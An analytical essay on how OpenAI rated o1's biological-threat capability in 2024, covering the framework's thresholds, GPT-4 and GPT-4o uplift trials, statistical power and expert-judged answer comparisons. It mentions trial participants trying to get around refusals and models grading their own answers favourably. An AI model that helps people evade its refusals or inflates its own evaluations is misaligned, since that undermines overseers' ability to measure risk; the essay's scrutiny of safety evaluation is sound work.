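# Question Sets or Human Trials: The Evidence Behind OpenAI's 2024 Biological Risk Rating for o1

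## What Medium and High meant in OpenAI's 2024 framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for rating the dangerous capabilities of its AI models and tying safeguards to those ratings. OpenAI published the first version, a beta, in December 2023 and used it throughout 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI rated two new models under this version, o1-preview and o1-mini, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Both received a Medium rating for biological threats, one step above Low and one below High.

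That rating rested mainly on expert-written questions, tests of laboratory know-how and the judgment of an internal group. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also run experiments in which people attempted tasks with and without an AI model's help, but those used the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Whether the September evidence could distinguish Medium from High is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what OpenAI meant by the two words.

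### The four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risks, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe injury for many people. It tracks four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, roughly a model's capacity to act and sustain itself without human help. A model receives a rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category.

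A model's overall score is the highest of its four category scores, which can mislead anyone who sees only the overall score. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety report on the model, rates GPT-4o Medium overall only because of persuasion, and Low for biological threats.

OpenAI applied the framework to itself. Its Preparedness team designed and ran the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended a level, and the company's leadership made the decision, which the board of directors could reverse.

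A model is Low for CBRN if its information is about as useful as what textbooks and search engines offer. It reaches Medium if it offers "meaningfully improved assistance" and so raises the ability of people who are already experts in a relevant advanced field to make a known threat. OpenAI's examples of this assistance are tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down), details of specific suppliers, and plans for distribution.

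A model is High if it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", meaning a threat that does not yet exist. It is also High if its improved assistance "enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" (OpenAI's example is an introductory undergraduate biology course) to create a CBRN threat. Critical, the top level, covers models that would let anyone at all make a known threat, let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process without human intervention.

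At Medium, people may find critical information faster or get more flexible explanations of how to vary a step. OpenAI considered this a limited risk because experts already have the knowledge and have a reputation to lose. It saw giving people with basic training the ability to create a threat as a major increase in access that called for "drastic action", above all in biology and chemistry, where materials are easier to get than in nuclear work. OpenAI included novel threats as a trigger because even a weak new threat is an early sign of worse ones, against which vaccines and other defences may not exist.

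### Who gets the help, and what help they need

Apart from novel threats, Medium and High differ in whom the model helps, and that determines what kind of help is useful. A trained virologist can already work in a laboratory but may lack time, or a detail that a published paper leaves out, so a model can help by improving the plan.

A beginner with the same plan may still fail. Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) gives the example of someone who has never used a pipette, who may measure tiny volumes badly or contaminate the tip by touching it against a bottle. Beginners may also not know which questions to ask when an experiment goes wrong. To help them succeed, a model would have to coach them through the laboratory work as well as plan it.

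OpenAI drew the line in the same place when it rated the new models. OpenAI (2024), in the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, concluded that o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat, which made them Medium. They did not enable non-experts, the company argued, because the task "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". (The card concentrates on biology because OpenAI thought it the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry.)

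The beta gives tacit knowledge as an example of Medium assistance, which does not fit that argument neatly. A model could give experts a good deal of unwritten laboratory knowledge and still be rated Medium. A high score on a test of tacit knowledge therefore does not settle the level by itself, because it also matters whether a beginner could act on the answers.

The novel-threat trigger concerns experts, so it does not fit the expert-versus-beginner division. The biology summary in the September card covers known threats and non-experts but does not mention novel threats.

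OpenAI also did not put a number on "meaningfully improved". The beta gives an example figure for cyberattacks, rating a model Medium if it more than halves the time operators need for key tasks, but the CBRN definitions have nothing comparable. OpenAI described its thresholds as "speculative" and promised to refine them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the beta existed but found it very vague in several places.

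### What hung on the difference

OpenAI scored each model before it added safeguards (the pre-mitigation score) and after (the post-mitigation score). The pre-mitigation score was meant to capture the most that the model could do. It came from a pre-mitigation model, a research version without the public model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

The framework allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and to continue developing it only if that score was High or below.

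OpenAI could therefore still release a model that scored High before mitigation, but only after safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium. These safeguards could include restricting access to trusted users. OpenAI also had to tighten security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without the safeguards. The framework required none of these measures for a model that scored Medium before mitigation.

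o1-preview and o1-mini were Medium from the start. The Safety Advisory Group also gave them Medium after mitigation, taking no credit for the refusal training, "to err on the side of caution". That was a conservative choice about the safeguards. But it put all the weight on the pre-mitigation score: had that been High, and had the group again given the safeguards no credit, the rule would have blocked the release.

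OpenAI changed the scale in April 2025, dropping the distinction between Low and Medium and keeping only High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The vocabulary of the tests

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with existing resources such as the internet. An uplift trial measures this directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing their results. A proxy test, such as a set of exam questions, measures only the model's own performance, which is then used to estimate its effect on people. Tacit knowledge ranges from unpublished practical details to manual skill.

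OpenAI also divided the making of a biological threat into five stages, listed here with rough definitions: ideation (forming a plan), acquisition (obtaining what the plan requires), magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release (spreading it).

The comparison with existing resources matters because a model's alarming answers provide no uplift if a quick search would turn up the same ones. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports the company's trial of GPT-4, makes this comparison a design principle. It also explains why OpenAI wanted people in the experiment. A person can rephrase a question, catch the model's mistakes and ask a follow-up, so the two together may get further than the model would alone on a fixed list of questions. A proxy test can miss this added capability, but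 it can also overstate the model's usefulness, since a beginner may be unable to use an answer the model knows.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, further divides uplift into knowledge-based uplift and "real uplift", its term for an improvement in what an unskilled person can do at the laboratory bench. Someone can gain a lot of knowledge without getting any better at bench work.

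### Two invented users

Suppose a virologist uses a new model to plan work on a known pathogen, and saves a week of reading. Is the model Medium?

On a strict reading, saving this virologist a week may not meet the definition, which requires an increase in *ability*, because the virologist could have done the same work a week later. OpenAI's rationale is looser and counts faster access to critical information. On that reading, a week is enough if it is "meaningful", which the beta leaves to judgment.

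The trial that would place the model is easy to describe. Two groups of virologists draft plans for the same task, one with the internet and the other with the internet and the model. Graders score the plans without knowing which group wrote them, and someone records how long each plan took. If the groups tie, the model is Low. If the group with the model is clearly ahead, it is Medium. The trial needs no laboratory work, because the virologists already have the bench skills and a better plan is a fair sign of greater ability. The beta's sample scorecard makes the same kind of comparison. Its three CBRN entries are invented, with letters in place of results, but each compares people who have a search engine and a GPT model with people who have only the search engine.

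A gap between the two groups of virologists, however large, would not show whether the model is also High because of the help it gives beginners. The model could also reach High by helping the virologists develop a novel threat, but a trial built on known threats would not detect that. The GPT-4 trial did not test for it. OpenAI thought models were unlikely to help with novel threats before they helped with information about known ones.

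Suppose a first-year student who has taken one biology course completes a laboratory procedure with the model's help and would have failed without it. High concerns this sort of help, but the inference from this result to a High rating has two gaps.

Nobody can tell by watching one student whether that student "would otherwise have failed". Finding out requires a second group of similar students who try the same procedure without the model. The experimenters must assign students to the groups at random, or the better students may end up in one group.

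The other gap is between completing one procedure and creating a threat. The definition covers a person who can *create* a CBRN threat, which means completing the whole process, and a single procedure is only part of one stage. Somebody still has to judge how well success with a harmless exercise predicts success with the whole process.

Righetti's proposal would close most of that gap. In this hypothetical "gold standard" trial, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and perhaps three months. The result would still need interpreting. Righetti asks whether a 5% success rate would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. The beta framework gives no figure. Read literally, "anyone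 with basic training" means nearly everyone who has taken the course, which seems far too lenient a standard for a weapon that one person could use. The 2025 revision did not clear this up. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch could not tell whether the new High threshold meant enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

A variant of the student example is even harder to classify. Suppose the model helps the student write a far better plan, but the student still fails in the lab. Under a literal reading of the definitions, this is neither Medium, because the student is not an expert, nor High, because no threat results. Yet a written test with student participants can detect this kind of improvement. The GPT-4 trial was a written test, and half of its participants were at student level. OpenAI acknowledged that the physical work might remain a sizable obstacle for such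 people.

Direct evidence for rating a model below High would show that beginners do no better in the laboratory with the model than without it, and that experts get no closer to a novel threat. In July 2024, *Los Alamos National Laboratory teams up with OpenAI to improve frontier model safety* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024) announced a first study of laboratory work with GPT-4o and noted that the earlier experiments had measured written tasks. As announced, even that study was to assess experts. In September, the o1 card described the laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos as still in development, and OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini without them.

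### The ratings of 2024

The September card covers o1-preview and o1-mini, so its scores belong to those two models. The full o1 followed on 5 December, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* (2024). The scores for the full o1 in later sections come from later OpenAI cards that list it for comparison.

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January | OpenAI publishes its trial of GPT-4 and finds at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive |
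| 8 August | OpenAI rates GPT-4o Low for biological threats |
| 12 September | OpenAI rates o1-preview and o1-mini Medium for biological threats, before and after mitigation |
| 5 December | OpenAI releases the full o1 |

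## Randomised trials with people: GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI reported two uplift trials in the months before it rated o1, one on GPT-4 in January 2024 and one on GPT-4o in August. In both, participants wrote answers to questions about making biological threats. OpenAI described the GPT-4 trial in enough detail for outsiders to dispute its statistics, but gave the GPT-4o trial a paragraph and a chart.

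### What a trial adds to a test of the model

In January, OpenAI argued that understanding access to dangerous information "requires testing with human participants". OpenAI was contrasting this with automated benchmarking, in which a program asks the model a fixed list of questions and checks its replies against stored answers. The resulting score isn't enough to calculate uplift, because it covers only the model.

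People sometimes get less out of a model than a fixed test does, although OpenAI expected them to get more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests the novices were not using them as well as they could have. A test of the models alone would have overstated what these novices could do, and it would have missed the fourfold gain because it has no control group.

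Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of uplift trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. They note that red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour, involves people but often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate reliably what the model caused. Random assignment provides that structure.

A trial also measures whether people choose to use the model. In the GPT-4 study its use was optional, and a small share of the people who had access never consulted it. OpenAI counted them anyway, reasoning that a real attacker might also dismiss a useful tool. That is a reasonable way to estimate average real-world help, but the framework's pre-mitigation score was supposed to measure the most a model could do.

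### The GPT-4 study

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional experience in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and samples), and 50 student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use only the internet, and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

The experts with GPT-4 used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students with GPT-4 used the standard version, because OpenAI restricted the research-only one to vetted experts working under supervision at a secure site.

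Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release. Every participant did all five in random order. An expert with a virology doctorate scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them with an automated grader.

The graders scored answers on three 10-point scales: accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the tacit details needed to carry them out), and innovation (whether it found a new approach). OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how hard they found it.

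| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| People with and without GPT-4 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research-only, no refusals | Standard, with refusals |
| Mean gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Mean gain in completeness (10-point scale) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Time saved | No evidence of any | No evidence of any |

The gain in completeness may overstate how much GPT-4 helped. Language models write long, detailed answers, whereas people searching the web do not always write down everything they find, so OpenAI could not tell whether the participants with GPT-4 knew more or only recorded more. Innovation scores were low in every group, and the model made no clear difference to how hard people found the tasks.

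Accuracy is the more interesting measure, and its scoring was harsh. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps in that category, because OpenAI reasoned that someone who fails at a basic step cannot succeed at the later ones. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that someone who missed an early step but got everything else right would score much like someone who knew nothing. Both points seem fair. The rule makes a high score a better sign of success, but it loses information about people with partial knowledge, among whom a model's help might first appear.

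OpenAI also counted how many people scored 8 or more out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, though again no difference was statistically significant.

The student results are the most relevant to a High rating, and they are the hardest to interpret. On two tasks, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts without it. But the average student gain was small, and the safeguards probably reduced it. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts', and OpenAI saw students spend a good deal of time trying to get around them. For this reason, an early forum summary, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, judged that the study likely underestimated how much GPT-4 could help students.

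The students were also not quite the beginners described in the definition of High. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set stricter criteria in a later trial at Amazon, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They required participants in the biology arm to have passed at least one relevant college course but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the life sciences.

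### The argument over the statistics

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. OpenAI ran a separate test for each metric, each task and each cohort. With enough tests at the 5% threshold, some differences will appear significant by chance, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. No difference was significant at the stricter threshold.

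According to a footnote, however, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy, and so had made no correction. The footnote does not give a p-value (the probability of such a difference by chance) or specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the correction was a mistake. He argued that Bonferroni is meant to stop researchers from making many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reporting the one that happens to work. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that people are more accurate with a language model. In Marcus's view, this called for only one test, which by OpenAI's own account was positive. He assumed the error was innocent but thought it understated the risk.

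He seems right about the main question. Splitting accuracy into five tasks and then holding each to a stricter threshold because there are several is a poor way to find out whether a model helps overall. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness presumably are. In OpenAI's defence, choosing total accuracy after seeing the data would raise the risk of a false positive above 5%, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that it had named total accuracy as the main outcome beforehand. The clean solution is Marcus's proposal for a follow-up with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

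Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more experts scored 8 or higher with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the random draw happened to put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task.

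He also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold on formulation, against one of the 25 without it, and called this a fourfold increase in the chance of success. That increase is based on five people. If those five had been equally likely to be in either group, four or more of them would have been in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. OpenAI also held that in principle only a full score of 10 indicates success at a task.

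Marcus's most important point is that failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. OpenAI mostly respected this, concluding that the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats" and that it did not know whether the increase was meaningful. Some readers were less careful, as the title of the forum summary shows. Walsh thought that even OpenAI's reference to a mild uplift in "threat creation" went too far, since participants had only looked for information.

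### How large an effect 25 people per group can show

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. OpenAI admitted that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. It didn't say how large, but a standard approximation gives an estimate.

The smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation being the typical spread of individual scores), is

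d = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and z₂ depends on the desired power. OpenAI tested only for improvement (a one-sided test), so z₁ is 1.645 at the 5% level. For the conventional 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With 25 people per group, √(2/25) is 0.283, so d is 2.49 × 0.283, or about 0.7.

The correction increases the required effect size, but OpenAI does not state how many comparisons it corrected for. If it corrected for all 50 (five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts), the significance level falls from 5% to 0.1%, z₁ rises to 3.09, and d becomes about 1.1. With an effect that large, the average person with GPT-4 would do better than roughly 87% of the people without it.

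Comparing this with the gains that OpenAI measured requires knowing the spread of the scores. The table assumes, for illustration, that accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points. It shows the chance that a test on one task would have detected a true gain of 0.88 points, the average gain among experts.

| Comparisons corrected for | Significance level | Effect detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points |
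|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 5% | 0.70 standard deviations | 46% |
| 10 (accuracy only) | 0.5% | 0.97 standard deviations | 15% |
| 50 (everything) | 0.1% | 1.11 standard deviations | 6% |

On these assumptions, if GPT-4 really did raise experts' accuracy by the amount observed, the corrected test on any given task would fail to detect the increase about 15 times out of 16, so a null result is very little evidence of safety.

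The same arithmetic explains the footnote. A modest improvement can be too small to detect on any single task but still be detectable in the total, because adding up five tasks averages out much of the luck in each. If a participant's luck on each task were independent of their luck on the others, the noise in the average would be smaller by a factor of √5, about 2.2, while the gain would stay the same.

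A larger trial could detect smaller effects, but detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Still assuming a spread of 2, OpenAI would have needed about 64 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.88 points on one task without a correction, and about 160 with the correction for 50 comparisons.

OpenAI saw that statistical conventions were part of the problem. It observed that much of modern statistics aims to limit false positives, but that false negatives may be far more harmful in a test for dangerous capabilities. A false alarm leads to extra safeguards and perhaps a delayed product, while a missed capability may lead to a release that nobody can undo. If that is right, a fixed 5% significance level with a Bonferroni correction prioritises avoiding the less serious error.

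One way to act on this is to accept more false alarms. In the example above, raising the significance threshold from 5% to 20% would raise the chance of detecting the 0.88-point gain from 46% to 76%. Another is to ask how large an effect the data still allow. With the same assumed spread, an observed gain of 0.88 on one task would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 2.0 points. Someone worried about a launch would look at the upper end. If a gain of 2 points would be alarming, the trial has not ruled it out, even though the result is not statistically significant.

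*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends something close to this, with estimates and confidence intervals instead of yes-or-no verdicts. But it also recommends a significance level of 0.5% before anyone announces a new causal effect. That threshold makes sense for a scientific claim, where the danger is believing something false, but applying it mechanically to a safety rating would make missed risks more common.

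OpenAI's study was not unusually small for its field. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, though Gupta and colleagues later recruited 527, spread over four kinds of weapon. Small samples are also a problem for trials in physical laboratories. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial planned for about 75 people per group. The researchers calculated afterwards that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because too few beginners had succeeded with the internet alone.

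### The GPT-4o test

For GPT-4o, OpenAI again worked with Gryphon Scientific on questions covering the five stages and recruited both experts and novices. This time it randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. The chart shows novices as well as experts in all three conditions, which fixes the worst flaw in the January study's student results. OpenAI measured each group's pass rate at each stage and rated the risk Low.

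Righetti, who had proposed the start-to-finish virus trial, later estimated from the chart that experts with the internet scored 30–50%, while novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. If these estimates are right, GPT-4o roughly doubled novices' scores on questions relevant to creating a biological threat, and novices using it did at least as well as experts with the internet.

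It is hard to see what rule led to a Low rating. A Low model is supposed to be about as useful as textbooks and search engines, but this one doubled the pass rate compared with a control group that had a search engine.

There are possible answers. Medium concerns help to experts, so OpenAI may have looked at the experts' bars and found the gain there too small. In that case readers need to know how small, and what would have been enough. Or OpenAI may have decided that better written answers do not make a novice able to create a threat, which is a respectable view and matches its later argument about o1. But then hardly any result for the novices could have changed the rating, and it is unclear what their half of the trial was for. The card offers neither explanation. It states that GPT-4o's capabilities were not "sufficient to meet our medium risk threshold" and leaves the threshold undefined.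 (OpenAI also ran automated tests, so the trial was not its only evidence.)

The written account leaves out most of the information needed to check the conclusion. It does not give the number of participants, the passing score, any significance test or confidence interval, or the rule connecting pass rates to a rating. It is also unclear whether the people with GPT-4o could use the internet, as the GPT-4 group could in January. If they could not, the trial compared the model with the internet instead of measuring how much the model adds to it.

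Chance is more likely to produce a large difference between groups when a trial has fewer participants. For example, a rise as large as 25% to 60% in the pass rate on a single question would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred trials with 25 novices in each group, but in more than one in twenty trials with ten in each group.

OpenAI reported another human experiment more fully in the same document. It surveyed more than 3,800 people to test whether GPT-4o's voice could shift political opinions, reported the effect sizes, and rated both voice and text against preregistered thresholds. So the company already had a method for tying a human experiment to a risk level. Security concerns may explain why it withheld the biology trial's questions, but they don't obviously explain why it also withheld the number of participants and the pass mark.

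*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a later reporting standard that Righetti co-wrote, would have required more. Under it, a company should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it fixed that interpretation before testing. The standard covers tests of the model alone, but its preliminary guidance on uplift trials adds that a report should be clear about what the trial had the power to show. To illustrate the first requirement, the paper describes an invented company that would raise its risk level if a model met three of five conditions, one of them a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. That figure has no official standing, but it gives a sense of scale, since the midpoints of Righetti's first and second ranges are 35 points apart.

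Gupta and colleagues also argue that even a randomised trial is difficult to interpret unless the researchers have specified the threshold beforehand. In the January study, OpenAI set 8 out of 10 as its level of concern for an individual answer, but it did not decide how many more people would have to reach that level before the model counted as dangerous. It listed setting such thresholds among the problems it had not solved.

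### Limits and costs

Both trials tested only written answers, which is their most important limit for telling Medium from High. OpenAI learned from the January study that dangerous information was easier to find than it had assumed. Step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips could be found with a quick search, yet bioterrorism remained rare, which suggested that the bottleneck was laboratory access and expertise. That makes a rise in written scores less worrying, but it also means that a written trial tests one of the easier parts of the problem.

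Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found written plans highly dubious as a stand-in for realistic threats. Laboratory trials avoid that objection, but the first ones were small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which describes the Los Alamos pilot with o1, acknowledges that the pilot lacked the power for statistically significant results.

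Other limits probably made GPT-4 look less useful than it was. OpenAI switched off its tools, including web browsing and data analysis, for security reasons. Participants worked alone, although groups have carried out some past attacks, and had to finish within a supervised five-hour session. The time limit mattered less for these tasks than it might seem, since all but two of the 100 participants finished in time and the median was about three hours. But someone planning a real attack could use a model for several weeks, and a five-hour session cannot show what they might learn in that time.

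OpenAI also called human trials costly, and named participants' pay, software and security as the main expenses. Pay alone does not look prohibitive for a company of OpenAI's size. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour, so full sessions for all 50 would have cost about $25,000. Even the 320 experts needed under the strictest version of the power calculation would have cost around $160,000. Recruiting and vetting that many qualified people, supervising them at a secure site and grading 1,600 answers by hand would be harder than paying them.

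Even a well-funded trial teaches a new group of people something about making biological threats, and the number of such people grows as other companies run their own trials. To limit this risk, OpenAI gave each of the five tasks a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into one working plan. It accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and confiscated the experts' phones. It also kept the sample small to expose as few people as it could without spoiling the study.

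So the precaution that protected the public also weakened the test. A trial big enough to rule out a worrying effect would have to expose several times as many people, and repeating it for every new model would mean exposing a fresh group each time. Testing the model alone avoids almost all of this exposure. For o1 in September, OpenAI reused the long-form questions this way and compared the model's answers with experts' written answers.

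## Expert-written questions as evidence for Medium

OpenAI based most of its case for Medium on long written questions like those people had answered in the GPT-4o trial. It gave these questions to o1-preview and o1-mini and scored the answers automatically. It also asked biologists to compare the models' answers with those of human experts, and let six biologists use o1-preview for a week. A separate test covered biological software. None of this work compared experts who had o1 with similar experts who did not.

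### The long-form questions

OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions, which cover critical and sensitive information at each of the five stages. Graders score the answers with detailed rubrics. OpenAI reported the pre-mitigation models' average accuracy at each stage over 200 trials.

Both models did well on acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, often much better than GPT-4o. Both did poorly on ideation, even though it was the only task in the GPT-4 trial on which more than a few people scored 9 or 10. This only slightly weakens the case for Medium, because an expert who sets out to reproduce a known threat has presumably already chosen one.

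OpenAI described the gains over GPT-4o as "significant uplifts". The word "uplifts" is confusing here because a model could beat GPT-4o easily without being more useful than a search engine.

The results are also less precise than one might expect from 200 trials. Repeated trials average out the luck in a model's answers, so if each trial is a simple pass or fail, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. But that margin does not account for luck in the choice of questions. OpenAI does not give the number of questions, and its wording suggests that there may have been only one per stage, as in the GPT-4 trial. If so, even 200 attempts would be a poor guide to how the model would do on other questions. In its system card for the later model o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that margins of error based on repeated attempts can be too narrow when a test has very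 few questions.

### o1-preview as the grader

In the GPT-4 trial, experts graded the answers and a program checked their grades. For o1, the pre-mitigation o1-preview graded all the answers, including its own, and OpenAI checked its grades against those of one trusted biosecurity expert. OpenAI then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's comments. It does not report how often the grader and the expert agreed, or whether they still agreed on new answers after the adjustments.

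Later research gives some reason to worry about self-grading. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade answers that a program could also grade correctly. When an answer failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On one coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, the
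 worst case in the study, although it made few mistakes there overall. On medical questions with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of models. Several other models were harder on themselves than on unrelated models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the graders' bias toward their own answers. The graders also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own, so o1-mini may have benefited from o1-preview's grading too.

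Nobody has published a measurement of o1-preview's bias when grading the biological questions. A bias of a few points would hardly matter if its lead over GPT-4o was large, and an inflated score would raise the risk rating, which is the safer error. The self-grading is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it gives little reason to doubt that the models had improved, which OpenAI also used human judges to assess.

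### The models' answers against experts' answers

OpenAI recruited 44 biology experts with PhDs as evaluators. For each comparison, an evaluator saw a model's answer and a human expert's answer to the same question, and chose the better one on accuracy, ease of understanding, and ease of carrying out the procedure in a laboratory. The human answers came from the GPT-4o trial. OpenAI drew each one at random from the three highest-scoring answers by experts who had used the internet, and formatted it to reduce differences in style.

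| Share of comparisons that the model won | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Understanding | 61.2% | 50.6% | 69.5% |
| Ease of execution | 54.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% |

The o1 figures are for the pre-mitigation models. OpenAI collected 5,575 comparisons across five model versions, including the two with safety training. It left those two out of the results because they consistently refused to answer at some stages. If the comparisons were split evenly, each figure in the table is based on about 1,100 of them.

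The comparisons aren't independent, because the same 44 people made all of them and the same human answers appeared repeatedly. If each stage had one question, there were at most 15 human answers. But even if the 1,100 comparisons were only as informative as 110 independent ones, chance would be unlikely to explain the 21-point rise in accuracy from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

Using the top three answers also made this a demanding test, because a model that beats the best internet-aided experts would presumably beat an average expert by more.

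The test probably favored the models in two ways. Language models tend to write everything down, as OpenAI had warned in January, and reformatting the experts' answers could not restore details they knew but left out. Also, nobody carried out any of the procedures, so "ease of execution" was judged only by reading them. o1-mini did best on that criterion, though its answers were no easier to understand than the experts'.

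The GPT-4o column is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ratings. GPT-4o roughly tied with some of the best internet-aided experts on accuracy and beat them on understanding, but OpenAI had rated it Low a month earlier. On a charitable reading, a model whose answers are about as good as what an expert can put together from the internet is comparable to existing resources, which is the definition of Low, and a model whose answers are clearly better has moved past Low. OpenAI does not spell out this reasoning, but it would explain why a win rate near 50% went with Low and a rate near 70% with Medium.

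### Why a win rate is not uplift

Uplift compares experts who have the model with similar experts who don't. The win rate compares the model's performance with an expert's, so either measure can be high when the other is low.

Suppose a good plan has ten necessary parts, and an expert with the internet finds eight of them. Model A finds those eight and one more. Its win rate against the expert is 100%, but it adds only one part to the expert's plan. Model B finds six parts, including the two the expert missed. It provides twice as much uplift as Model A, even though its win rate is 0%.

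The example assumes that the expert takes everything useful from the model. Real users may not, as Zhang and colleagues found with novices. An expert might distrust a correct answer because it contradicts their usual practice, or waste a day on a wrong one.

It is plausible to infer uplift from the win rate because the evaluators were biologists. When they compared two answers, they usually thought o1-preview's was more accurate, so experts with access to the model would probably see the value of its answers and use them. Some uplift is therefore likely, but the win rate doesn't show how much. A 72% win rate could come from answers that were slightly better most of the time or from answers that fixed serious errors.

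### Six biologists with o1-preview

OpenAI had six expert biologists work on the long-form questions over a week, during which they could have extended conversations with the pre-mitigation o1-preview. This was more realistic than the five-hour sessions of the GPT-4 trial, because the biologists could come back to a problem after thinking about it.

All six found o1-preview significantly useful beyond what the internet offered and said it sped up their searches. Two said it was significantly helpful for information they wouldn't have found online. Two valued it for organising results and for explaining technical protocols in plainer terms. They also found that it adapted protocols well to new conditions but often invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols. Some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

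In its overview of the tests, OpenAI says this one was meant to find out how well experts perform with the model "vs. without". But there was no group without the model, and OpenAI published the experts' opinions instead of scores for their answers.

Opinions about speed are particularly hard to interpret. OpenAI had timed people in the GPT-4 trial and found no evidence that the model saved them time. o1-preview may well have saved people time, but only a timed trial with a comparison group could have shown this.

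The sample of six experts was also very small. Even if they were a random sample of biologists, the fact that all six found the model useful would be compatible with as few as 54% of biologists finding it useful. Two of the six found information they could not have found online, which would be compatible with anywhere from 4% to 78% of biologists doing so. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with o3-mini and seven experts, four mentioned such information.

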